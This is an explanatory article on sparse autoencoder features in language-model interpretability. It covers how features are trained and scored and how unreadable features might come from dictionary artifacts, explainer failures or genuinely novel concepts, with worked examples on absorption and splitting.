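# Telling new machine concepts from dictionary and explainer failures

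## Dictionary features and how they are described

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few pieces from a large learned set, typically between 16,000 and 260,000. Researchers hope that each piece, or feature, stands for one thing a person could name, such as legal language or words beginning with W. Many features do, but many others get no good description, even from the language models that now write most of the descriptions. An unreadable feature might be a defect of the autoencoder, a familiar idea that nobody recognized, or a distinction that the model uses but people don't. The texts on which the feature is active may look equally puzzling in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

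### Activations and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers, in fixed proportions. Much interpretability research assumes that models encode concepts as directions. For example, the activations would lie further along a "legal language" direction when the text is a court ruling.

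Individual neurons would be the simplest place to look for concepts, but they often respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

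A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose three concepts are represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, pointing 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, measuring along its own arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct value for all three concepts. If two concepts are present, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

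Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire doubts that large models do this. In a 2026 essay that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata instead blames the muddled neurons of early studies on "several ordinary, mostly fixable issues". From preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. If that holds up, researchers may need dictionaries less than they thought, but an unreadable neuron would still pose the same puzzle as an unreadable feature.

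### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this for two small models. The method has two halves. Let $x$ be the activations for one token, a list of $n$ numbers. The encoder turns them into a longer list $h$ of $m$ numbers:

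$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

$W$ is a table of learned weights with one row for each feature, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entry $h_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and the feature is active when $h_i$ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i v_i + c$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $c$ is another learned offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make this loss small, averaged over many tokens:

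$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |h_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes the total feature activation with weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at zero, the autoencoder could rebuild $x$ from any combination of features. A very high $\alpha$ leaves few features active and a poor reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the $v_i$ longer and the $h_i$ smaller. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest activations for each token.

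Training rewards a dictionary for reconstructing activations accurately from few active features, and no term in the loss refers to meaning. Whether the directions that minimize this loss are also the ones the model uses is an empirical question. The two sets can differ, for instance when a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into narrower ones (feature splitting) or when a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one (feature absorption). In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature, which is a number the network computes, from a concept, which is a characteristic a text may or may not have. They call a feature interpretable when its values follow the presence of a single concept.

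### Writing and scoring a description

Nobody can interpret a hundred thousand features by hand, so language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. They then give an explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 short passages on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and ask what the passages have in common. Finally, they give the description to a scorer, also a language model, along with 100 new passages where the feature is active and 100 where it is not, and ask which ones activate the feature. The scorer's performance is the description's interpretability score.

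For yes-or-no answers one can use balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the scorer says yes when the feature is active, and how often it says no when it is not. A scorer that guesses gets 0.5. Suppose a feature is active on mentions of passenger ferries, and take ten active and ten inactive passages. With the description "passenger ferries", the scorer recognizes nine of the ten active passages and rejects all ten inactive ones, for a score of ½ (0.9 + 1.0) = 0.95. With the description "travel", it accepts all ten active passages but also two inactive ones about holidays, which gives ½ (1.0 + 0.8) = 0.90. The bad description has barely lost anything, because most randomly chosen passages have nothing to do with travel. Now replace the inactive passages with ten about trains, airports and cargo ships:

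| Description | Random inactive passages | Closely related inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| "passenger ferries" | 0.95 | ½ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.90 |
| "travel" | 0.90 | ½ (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.55 |

The choice of inactive passages can therefore decide whether a vague description passes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. It also uses separate articles for writing descriptions and for testing them.

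The older method, simulation, is more demanding because the scorer must predict a strength for every token from the description alone. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and 0 for chance. For example, in the sentence "The ferry left the harbour at noon", the feature might have strength 8 on "ferry", 2 on "harbour" and 0 on the other five words. A scorer given the good description predicts 10 on "ferry" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation is 0.97. A scorer given "travel" predicts 10 on "ferry", "left" and "harbour" and 0 elsewhere, and the correlation falls to 0.60. Real scores pool many such sentences.

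They also tend to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five features of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the predictions were slightly worse than chance.

Such scores are not very reliable for a single feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied one part of the procedure at a time and found that, for simulation scores on the model Pythia-160M, the random draw of example passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that a description is accurate. In fuzzing tests, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked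 and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests of this kind for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. A rule that ignores the description and accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, on marks that Chen rebuilt from the site's code. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores descriptions, and falls to that rule's level or lower when the descriptions are shuffled.

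Even an honest high score on a predictive test cannot show whether a description captures what a direction does or only something that goes along with it. The OpenAI researchers who introduced simulation gave this warning, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats it.

### Three causes of a low score

If a feature repeatedly scores badly on fresh passages and with careful negatives, noise is no longer a plausible explanation. Three possible causes remain, and the score doesn't show which is responsible.

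A dictionary failure is a feature that results from the way the dictionary was trained or from its training data, and does not correspond to a unit that the model uses. For example, a feature might be active on "Danube" and "Loire" in some sentences but not in others, and also on some commas in recipes, while another feature covers the remaining rivers. No rule separates the two groups, and a dictionary trained from a different random start would divide the rivers differently.

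In an explainer failure, the feature encodes a concept that people already have, but the explainer did not find it or did not state it. Imagine a feature that is active on every word inside a quotation, where the opening quotation mark is usually sixty tokens back. An explainer given only 32-token passages might describe it as "general narrative text", while a reader with the whole page would recognize the pattern at once. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B with no simple pattern in the texts where it is active and a detection score of only 0.6. Raising its activation makes the model produce words related to reputation, an ordinary concept that the explainer missed because it examined the input rather than the output. More effort can also help. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated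 agent revised its descriptions of the same features in one layer over several rounds, raising their average functional score from 2.62 to 3.94.

The remaining cause is a novel concept, a distinction that the model represents and uses but that people have no word or ready concept for. In an invented example, a feature is active at certain points in contracts, folk tales and bug reports, and in all three it helps the model predict how the next paragraph will go. Editors who read the passages see nothing in common, but after studying two hundred labelled cases they begin to sort new passages correctly, though none of their existing terms fits what they have learned to see.

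*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system that helps researchers diagnose bad descriptions, illustrates the difficulty. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score doesn't distinguish failures of the autoencoder from failures of the explainer, and they sort features by hand and by classifier into five categories. One is for well-explained features, two are for patterns that the explainer missed (in the wording or in the context), and two are for faults of the autoencoder. One of these faults, "noisy activation", means that a feature is active on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. The contracts, folk tales and bug reports would almost certainly be put in this category. *DECODE* has no category for a pattern that is coherent to the model but not to the person labelling it, which is reasonable for a tool meant to clean up a dictionary. However, this means the sorting can't show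 how many features represent novel concepts, or whether any do.

### Three senses of "outside human vocabulary"

People who say that a model has concepts outside human vocabulary may mean different things. The weakest claim is that a language has no single word for something that a phrase can convey. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the examples of Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly a warm and sociable coziness, and Korean "jeong", an affection that grows only with time. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English has one word for both. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Xeno-Interpretability* that having a word for something and having a representation of it are separate properties. A missing word is not much of an obstacle for an explainer, which can use a whole sentence.

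A stronger claim is that people do not yet have the concept but could learn it. Hewitt and colleagues cite move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised the best human players and may have rested on a general pattern that no one had thought of. Their clearer case is chess, where four top grandmasters learned new concepts that researchers had extracted from the program AlphaZero. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description may exist for any such concept, but the claim depends on whether readers can follow that description with the concepts they already have. If a page of text takes a month of practice to understand, working through it is closer to learning a new concept than to having it translated into familiar ones.

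The strongest claim is that no translation is possible. Pierucci and colleagues coin "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls such things "alien concepts". It also proposes the opposite conjecture, that humans can understand everything important in the behavior of a suitably defined class of intelligences, but gives no argument for it. Hewitt and colleagues also use "alien" for the chess concepts, which people did learn, so the word alone doesn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding.

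Pierucci and colleagues argue that untranslatable features could exist. All finite descriptions can be arranged in a list, but the ways of dividing an infinite space of internal states in two cannot, so some divisions have no finite description. They also note that a real network has only finitely many states, so every division can in principle be described, if only by an absurdly long inventory of its members. Most of these divisions are arbitrary, and no model uses them. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that any particular unreadable feature is untranslatable.

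"Unknown" is a looser word than "novel". When Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, they mean concepts that a researcher could not have named in advance as the answer to a question. For example, surprise might turn out to predict which headlines people click on, even though everyone knows what surprise is. A novel concept is one that people would need to learn or could not learn at all. These two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because people who fail to learn a concept may have had too few examples or a poor teacher.

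## What each explanation of an unreadable feature predicts

If language models contain few novel concepts, an unreadable feature is much more likely to result from a failure of the dictionary or the explainer. Several authors have tried to work out from general principles how common novel concepts should be.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine understands ($C_M$) with the concepts its human interpreter understands ($C_H$). If every machine concept is also a human one, the interpreter can recognize everything the machine uses. Otherwise, some machine concepts fall outside $C_H$, though people may come to understand some of these with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest alien concepts, meaning that they have no effective translation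 into human terms.

They conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to the model's behavior. The conjecture would still hold if a model had thousands of alien concepts with trivial effects. Their broader conjecture is that people can understand everything important in such an intelligence's behavior. They call this the strong form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The weak form only requires that people can understand most of it.

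A conjecture about what people can understand needs some limit on what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation should be readable and fairly short, with a length that grows more slowly than the number of parameters in the model and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. This rules out explaining a feature by listing every passage that activates it. They also point out that interpretability research could hardly proceed if people couldn't understand most of a model's concepts, which is a reason to hope that the conjecture is true but not evidence for it.

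Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two claims. The stronger claim is that all sufficiently large learning systems, perhaps given similar data, end up with the same concepts. If so, a large enough model would have no novel concepts, and every unreadable feature would come from a failure of the dictionary or the explainer. The weaker claim is that people could learn whatever concepts a machine has. A model might then still have many novel concepts, which people could learn with the right teaching.

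### Counting possible distinctions

Pierucci and colleagues argue for untranslatable features on the grounds that there are more ways to divide a model's internal states than there are finite descriptions. A version of this argument also applies to real networks, which have finitely many states. A network with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ possible yes-or-no distinctions among them, because each state can fall on either side. A toy network with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ distinctions, a number with 309 digits. The number of possible 100-character strings of letters and spaces has only 144 digits, so almost none of the distinctions can have a 100-character description of its own.

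Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't show how many of the $2^N$ distinctions are representations. They reserve that word for a structure that tracks some regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation in a reproducible way. The universal approximation theorems they cite have the same limit. These theorems show that neural networks can approximate a very broad class of functions, whether or not people find those functions intelligible, but they don't show which functions networks learn in training.

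The counting argument has a further problem with dictionary features, which all have short descriptions by the standard of Pierucci and colleagues. They allow descriptions in mathematics and code, and one of their examples of a describable property is that a certain direction exceeds a threshold. A dictionary feature is active when a weighted sum of the activations, plus an offset, is above zero. For Pythia-70M, the 512 weights and one offset fit in about a kilobyte at 16 bits each. Unreadable features lack a description in terms of the text that people read, and counting strings of symbols doesn't show how many features lack one.

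### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical argument on the other side in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations, and ask when one agent's internal variables must be recoverable from the other's. Each agent uses a latent, an unobserved variable that explains why different parts of the observations go together.

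Suppose an archive contains letters in Dutch and Korean, and suppose, unrealistically, that the language is the only thing connecting the words within a letter. Someone tears every letter in half. The language of a letter then has two properties:

- **Mediation:** once you know the language, one half of the letter gives you no further information about the other half.
- **Redundancy:** you can tell the language from either half alone.

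Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties "natural". They prove that if one agent's latent is natural and the other agent's latent satisfies mediation, the second latent determines the first. Intuitively, any information the two halves share has to pass through the second latent. The halves share a language, so a reader who can fully explain why the halves match must have some variable that determines the language, whatever the reader calls it.

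They also prove that only natural latents carry this guarantee. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias twice. The bias explains any connection between the flips, but a single flip isn't enough to reveal it. A second agent could use the result of the first flip as its latent. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once the first flip is known, the second adds no information about it. But the bias can't be recovered from that agent's latent. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions do, so little uncertainty remains about a nearly natural latent once the other agent's latent is known.

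This gives some reason to expect people and models to share concepts that show up throughout a text, such as its language or topic. However, the theorem assumes that both agents predict the observations equally well. If a model predicts text better than a person does, the theorem doesn't cover the distinctions that give it that advantage. The theorem also doesn't require the translation to be simple. A person's concepts might together determine the value of a model's variable through a rule too complicated for anyone to follow. If novel concepts exist, they are more likely to be distinctions that can be read from only one part of a text, or ones that people don't use when they predict what comes next.

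### Are familiar concepts common or just easier to find?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that shared concepts are the default in practice, at least to a large extent. Part of their evidence is that researchers have found so many human-interpretable concepts in neural networks. Pierucci and colleagues find it puzzling that researchers keep finding familiar concepts when networks could represent so many different things. They compare this to the Fermi paradox about the apparent absence of aliens.

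They answer that researchers mostly use methods that can only find familiar concepts. To train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, a researcher needs examples labelled with that property. To find a direction for refusal, a researcher starts by collecting requests the model refuses and requests it accepts. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether their features receive readable descriptions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, observe a similar habit in research on whether models have beliefs or desires, where methods typically map findings onto the categories of everyday psychology.

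This argument is a good reply to the claim that the record of familiar findings rules out novel concepts, but it isn't evidence that they exist, because the same methods would produce the same record if there were none.

Familiar labels can also hide small differences. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares features with the letters of the alphabet in 36 sparse autoencoders, for 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter. Only 5% of the features roughly match their letter. Most often, in 55% of the pairs, the feature covers almost all of the letter's tokens but is 2.7 times as large as it should be. The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start, so the feature for "b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Someone who labels it "words beginning with b" will get a respectable score and miss the difference. Hewitt and colleagues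 expect many apparently shared concepts to differ in this way, and would rather give a model's version of "sentiment" a new name than assume it is the same as ours. But "the letter near the start" is easy to say and understand, so differences of this kind could be very common without any feature being hard to translate.

The main reason to expect familiar concepts is that language models learn from text written by people. Human categories are among the regularities in that text, so a model that represents them will predict it better. Later training on human instructions and preferences adds to the effect. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap between model and human concepts, but they add that training also creates intermediate steps that are useful for prediction and need not correspond to anything people have thought of.

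*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also warns that training on human text does not guarantee familiar concepts. The evidence it mentions comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. AlphaZero, the source of the chess concepts that grandmasters learned, trained this way by playing against itself, without any human games. So the best examples of novel machine concepts come from systems that were much less likely than a language model to acquire human concepts.

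Hewitt and colleagues doubt that larger models would be more like us. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but expect it to widen as machines overtake us. This is plausible, but better performance doesn't always require new concepts. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic using ideas from a school textbook. In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Pierucci and colleagues report that outside mathematicians were able to check and analyze its argument.

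### Identifying a representation without interpreting it

General arguments therefore leave open whether novel concepts exist and how many there are, so the question has to be settled feature by feature. Pierucci and colleagues usefully distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activation, and intervene on it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms what it distinguishes. Similarly, biologists can describe the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whale calls and how these combine, but much of what the calls are for remains unknown.

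Because identification doesn't depend on interpretation, Pierucci and colleagues can say what a candidate xeno-representation, their term for a distinction with no adequate human counterpart, should look like:

1. Researchers can find it reproducibly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it changes the model's computation or behavior.
3. The available methods describe it only weakly, or give descriptions that keep changing, while the structure itself stays stable.

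They recommend comparing each intervention with pushes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. They also recommend using one set of data to find candidates and another to test them, because a researcher who tries thousands of features against hundreds of outcomes will find some striking relationships by luck.

A feature that meets the first two conditions is unlikely to be a dictionary failure. The third condition is less helpful, since a weak description also defines an explainer failure. The Gemma feature for words related to reputation had a poor description at first and a real effect on the output. If it was also reproducible, it would have qualified as a candidate until Paulo and colleagues examined what the model wrote. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that a representation with a clear causal role may later turn out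 to have an ordinary interpretation.

In one of their hypothetical examples, a feature is active on false promises in conversation, musical cadences that avoid the expected ending, exceptions that alter how a legal rule is read, and late branches that change a program's result. "An expectation that is later revised" roughly covers all of these, but the model might be using a more precise distinction. To find out, one could collect cases that fit the phrase and check whether the feature is inactive on some of them. If it is, and the model treats those cases differently, the phrase leaves something out. One could then check whether a longer phrase captures it.

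"The model has a concept we lack" can excuse almost any failed explanation unless we test it against the alternatives. Hewitt and colleagues discuss methods that highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network. In some studies, neither people nor numerical measures could distinguish the highlights for a trained network from those for an untrained one. Critics concluded that the methods don't work, but Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the highlights may instead show something people can't comprehend. Both readings fit that result, so choosing between them requires a test for which they predict different outcomes.

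### Predictions for five tests

The definitions of the three causes imply different results on five kinds of test:

| Test | Dictionary failure | Explainer failure | Novel concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replication:** train another dictionary from a different seed | Usually no matching feature | Usually a matching feature | Usually a matching feature |
| **Intervention:** remove or strengthen the feature | Little more effect than a random direction of the same size | A specific, repeatable effect | A specific, repeatable effect |
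| **Prediction:** add the feature to a forecast based on named concepts | No improvement on new data | An improvement that disappears once the missed concept is included | An improvement that remains as more named concepts are included |
| **Better explainers:** use more context, more examples or other methods | No description works on new passages | A familiar description works | Descriptions remain weak or keep changing |
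| **Teaching:** show people labelled passages, then test them on new ones | People do no better than chance | People succeed and can soon say what the pattern is | People may succeed after practice, but cannot put the pattern in familiar terms |

Replication and intervention should give the same results for an explainer failure as for a novel concept, because in both cases the feature is a real unit of the model and neither test depends on a person understanding it. Replication can also miss a dictionary failure, because two dictionaries trained with the same loss on the same data may produce the same artifact.

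The prediction test can distinguish between the remaining two explanations, but its result depends on the list of named concepts. Suppose a feature helps predict whether a model will refuse a request, even after accounting for fifty known concepts. The feature may represent something new, or it may represent an ordinary concept that nobody thought to include. A longer and more varied list makes the second possibility less likely but can't rule it out.

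Better explainers run into the same difficulty, but it helps to use several that fail in different ways. Some can read longer passages, and others can examine the model's output. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses no example texts. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can then describe features it has not seen, including features from separately trained dictionaries. If this kind of explainer produces a familiar description that also predicts activations on new passages, the feature was unreadable because earlier explainers failed. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a model trained to describe features in ordinary language will produce a description whether or not an adequate one exists.

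Teaching is the closest thing to a direct test for a novel concept. The AlphaZero researchers searched for concepts that were both new and teachable. If a person learns to sort new passages correctly, the feature follows a pattern that people can grasp. If people can't learn to sort them, the feature could be a truly alien concept or a dictionary failure. Replication and intervention tests should still distinguish the two, so they are worth running as well.

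### A worked example with invented numbers

How much should one of these tests change a researcher's mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer. It multiplies the initial probability of each cause by the probability that the cause would produce the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. **All the numbers in the following example are invented.**

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 unreadable features, of which 800 are dictionary failures, 190 are explainer failures and 10 are novel concepts. The researcher tests whether each feature both reappears in a second dictionary and has a specific effect on the model's output. Dictionary failures pass this test with probability 0.2, while explainer failures and novel concepts pass with probability 0.8.

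| Cause | Features before the test | Probability of passing | Features that pass | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary failure | 800 | 0.2 | 160 | 50% |
| Explainer failure | 190 | 0.8 | 152 | 47.5% |
| Novel concept | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2.5% |

For a novel concept, the calculation is:

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.80 \times 0.2 + 0.19 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.008}{0.32} = 0.025$$

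The test removed 640 of the 800 dictionary failures, but there are still 19 explainer failures for every novel concept, as there were before. More tests of the same sort wouldn't change that ratio. Even if they eventually removed every dictionary failure, only 10 of the 200 original features left, or 5%, would be novel concepts. A researcher who reports that an unreadable feature is probably novel because it is stable and causally important would be wrong about 19 times in 20 even then.

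So the researcher needs a test on which explainer failures and novel concepts give different results. Suppose a much better explainer finds a good description for 95% of the explainer failures that passed, and for 5% of the other features. About 8 explainer failures and 8 novel concepts still have no good description, so the two are now equally likely. But 152 dictionary failures also remain, for which there was nothing to describe. The researcher then tries to teach people the remaining features. If people learn 80% of the explainer failures and novel concepts but appear to learn 5% of the dictionary failures, about 20 features are left, and 6 of them are novel concepts. Together, the three tests have raised the share of novel concepts from 1% to 31%.

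The calculation also assumes that each test adds independent evidence. If the better explainer and the teachers both rely on the same short passages, they may miss the same familiar pattern, and the second failure should count for much less than the first.

Rough real figures exist for some of the starting proportions. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to sort the 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and used a classifier to extend each expert's judgments to the features that expert had not inspected. Among the features that were not well explained, the three sortings attributed 84% to 90% to the dictionary and the rest to the explainer. These figures are close to the invented 80% and 19%. But any novel concepts would be hidden in them, since *DECODE* has no category for novel concepts. Kim and colleagues also note that their classifier assumes that features with similar profiles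 have the same cause, which is wrong when different failures look identical.

The proportion of novel concepts is therefore the least certain number in the example, and the result depends heavily on it. Stability and causal tests could raise the probability of a novel concept to at most 50% if novel concepts and explainer failures were equally common, but to at most about 0.1% if there were a thousand explainer failures for every novel concept.

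## How the training objective of a dictionary distorts concepts

In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts blamed the dictionary for most of the features that were not well explained. Some of these failures are predictable, because the dictionary's training loss favors certain arrangements of features regardless of which concepts the model has.

### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks which features can remain once training has minimized the loss. Dorrell uses the same loss as Cunningham and colleagues, with every direction fixed at length 1, but writes the sparsity weight $\alpha$ as $2\lambda$. To simplify the problem, Dorrell removes the encoder and lets each token's feature activations take whatever nonnegative values minimize the loss. A real encoder may not be able to produce these values, so the results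 describe what training pushes toward.

At a minimum, no small change to the features can lower the loss. Dorrell considers what happens if we mix a little of the other features' activity into feature $d$. The effect on the reconstruction depends on the angles between the directions. The effect on the penalty depends on what the other features do while $d$ is off, because an activation of zero can't go any lower. If no such change helps, the following must hold:

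$$\left(1-\cos\theta_{dj}\right)_{j\neq d} \;\in\; \mathrm{conv}\left\{\left(\frac{h_j^{[i]}}{\bar h_j}\right)_{j\neq d} \;:\; h_d^{[i]}=0\right\}$$

The right-hand side has one point for each token $i$ on which feature $d$ is off. The point's coordinates are how active each other feature is on that token, relative to that feature's average $\bar h_j$. "Conv" means the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of these points. The left-hand side is a single point that depends on the angles $\theta_{dj}$ between $d$'s direction and the others, and it must lie inside the hull.

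The condition is easier to use with only two features, $d$ and $e$. As long as both are off on at least one token, it becomes:

$$1-\cos\theta_{de} \;\le\; \max_{i:\,h_d^{[i]}=0} \frac{h_e^{[i]}}{\bar h_e}$$

Suppose $e$ is active only on tokens where $d$ is also active, as a "labrador" feature would be if there were a "dog" feature. The right-hand side is then 0, so the cosine must be 1 and the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has no feature that turns on only while another, different feature is active. But a single token where $e$ is active without $d$ can be enough to satisfy the inequality. The left-hand side never exceeds 2, so it is enough if $e$'s activation on that token is twice its average over all tokens, including those where it is off.

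### Why a feature for "sta" would skip "state"

Many human concepts imply others. Suppose a model has two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for words that start with "sta" and one for the word "state". The activations for "stamp" contain only the first direction, while those for "state" contain both.

A tidy dictionary would have one feature for each direction. But training can reduce the loss by turning the "state" feature halfway toward the "sta" direction and switching the "sta" feature off whenever the word is "state":

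| Word | Total activation, tidy dictionary | Total activation, with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "stamp" | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| "state" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1.41 = 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, but absorption lowers the penalty on "state" from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Absorption also makes the dictionary satisfy the pairwise condition. In the tidy dictionary, the "state" feature is never active without the "sta" feature, so the condition requires $1 \le 0$, which is false. After absorption, the cosine between the two directions is 0.71. If "state" makes up 1% of tokens, the condition requires $0.29 \le 100$, which is true.

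An explainer given examples of the "sta" feature active on "stamp", "stable" and "status" will probably describe it as "words starting with sta". This description is almost right and should score well against random passages, but the score falls if the inactive passages include "state". The explainer may then compare "state" with "status" by meaning, grammar, spelling and context. It could fail to find a rule, because the exception arises from "state" having its own feature in the dictionary. If "start", "station" and "standard" also have their own features, the "sta" feature is left with an odd assortment of words. These might look like a subtle category that people lack, although the model in this example represents nothing unfamiliar. Checking which other features are active on the missing words resolves the confusion, because the "sta" feature and the features for individual words together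 cover exactly the words that start with "sta".

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a real case in a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can correctly name that word's first letter. A separate feature for variants of "short" is active instead. It is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main feature, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first deleted the "starts with S" part of its direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

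Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The count of cases is probably too low, because it leaves out those where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature is weakly active.

Absorption also makes the replication and intervention tests less reliable. The "short" feature has a strong and specific effect on the output, and dictionaries trained with other seeds may well contain a similar one. Features shaped by absorption could therefore pass both tests much more often than the 20% assumed for dictionary failures in the worked example.

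### Splitting without a natural end

Feature splitting is another way to satisfy Dorrell's condition. A small dictionary may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for its digits, letters and encoded ASCII characters. The narrower features are never active together, so none of them depends on another. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

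We shouldn't infer much from a general feature missing from a dictionary. A model could represent both "mathematics" and "geometry", and a large dictionary might still contain only features for the branches of mathematics.

Splitting also doesn't have to follow distinctions that people would make. Suppose a token activates two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4. The total activation is 7, but a single feature in the token's direction would need only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. If the dictionary has room, the loss is lower when this combination has its own feature. The new feature might respond to a mixture of familiar properties that would take a paragraph to list.

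Dorrell shows that, in the extreme, one feature per token is optimal. Tokens can share a feature without raising the loss only if they lie in the same direction from the offset $c$, or so close to $c$ that they need no feature. Extra features stop helping once no token has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda$. The features don't become the model's own units at any particular dictionary size, which is a problem for the idea that a large enough dictionary would find a final set of atomic features. Experts who audit badly described features also report splits that seem arbitrary.

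A dictionary can also merge things that the model keeps apart. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a penalty on the number of active features rather than their total strength. Suppose $k$ members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, are present at once. Giving each one a feature costs $k\lambda$. One shared feature costs only $\lambda$, but adds a reconstruction error of $kr^2$ if each member differs from the shared direction by $r$. The shared feature is therefore cheaper when:

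$$\lambda > \frac{r^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three kinds of fruit and $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang calls this absorption too, but here the general feature replaces the specific ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe.

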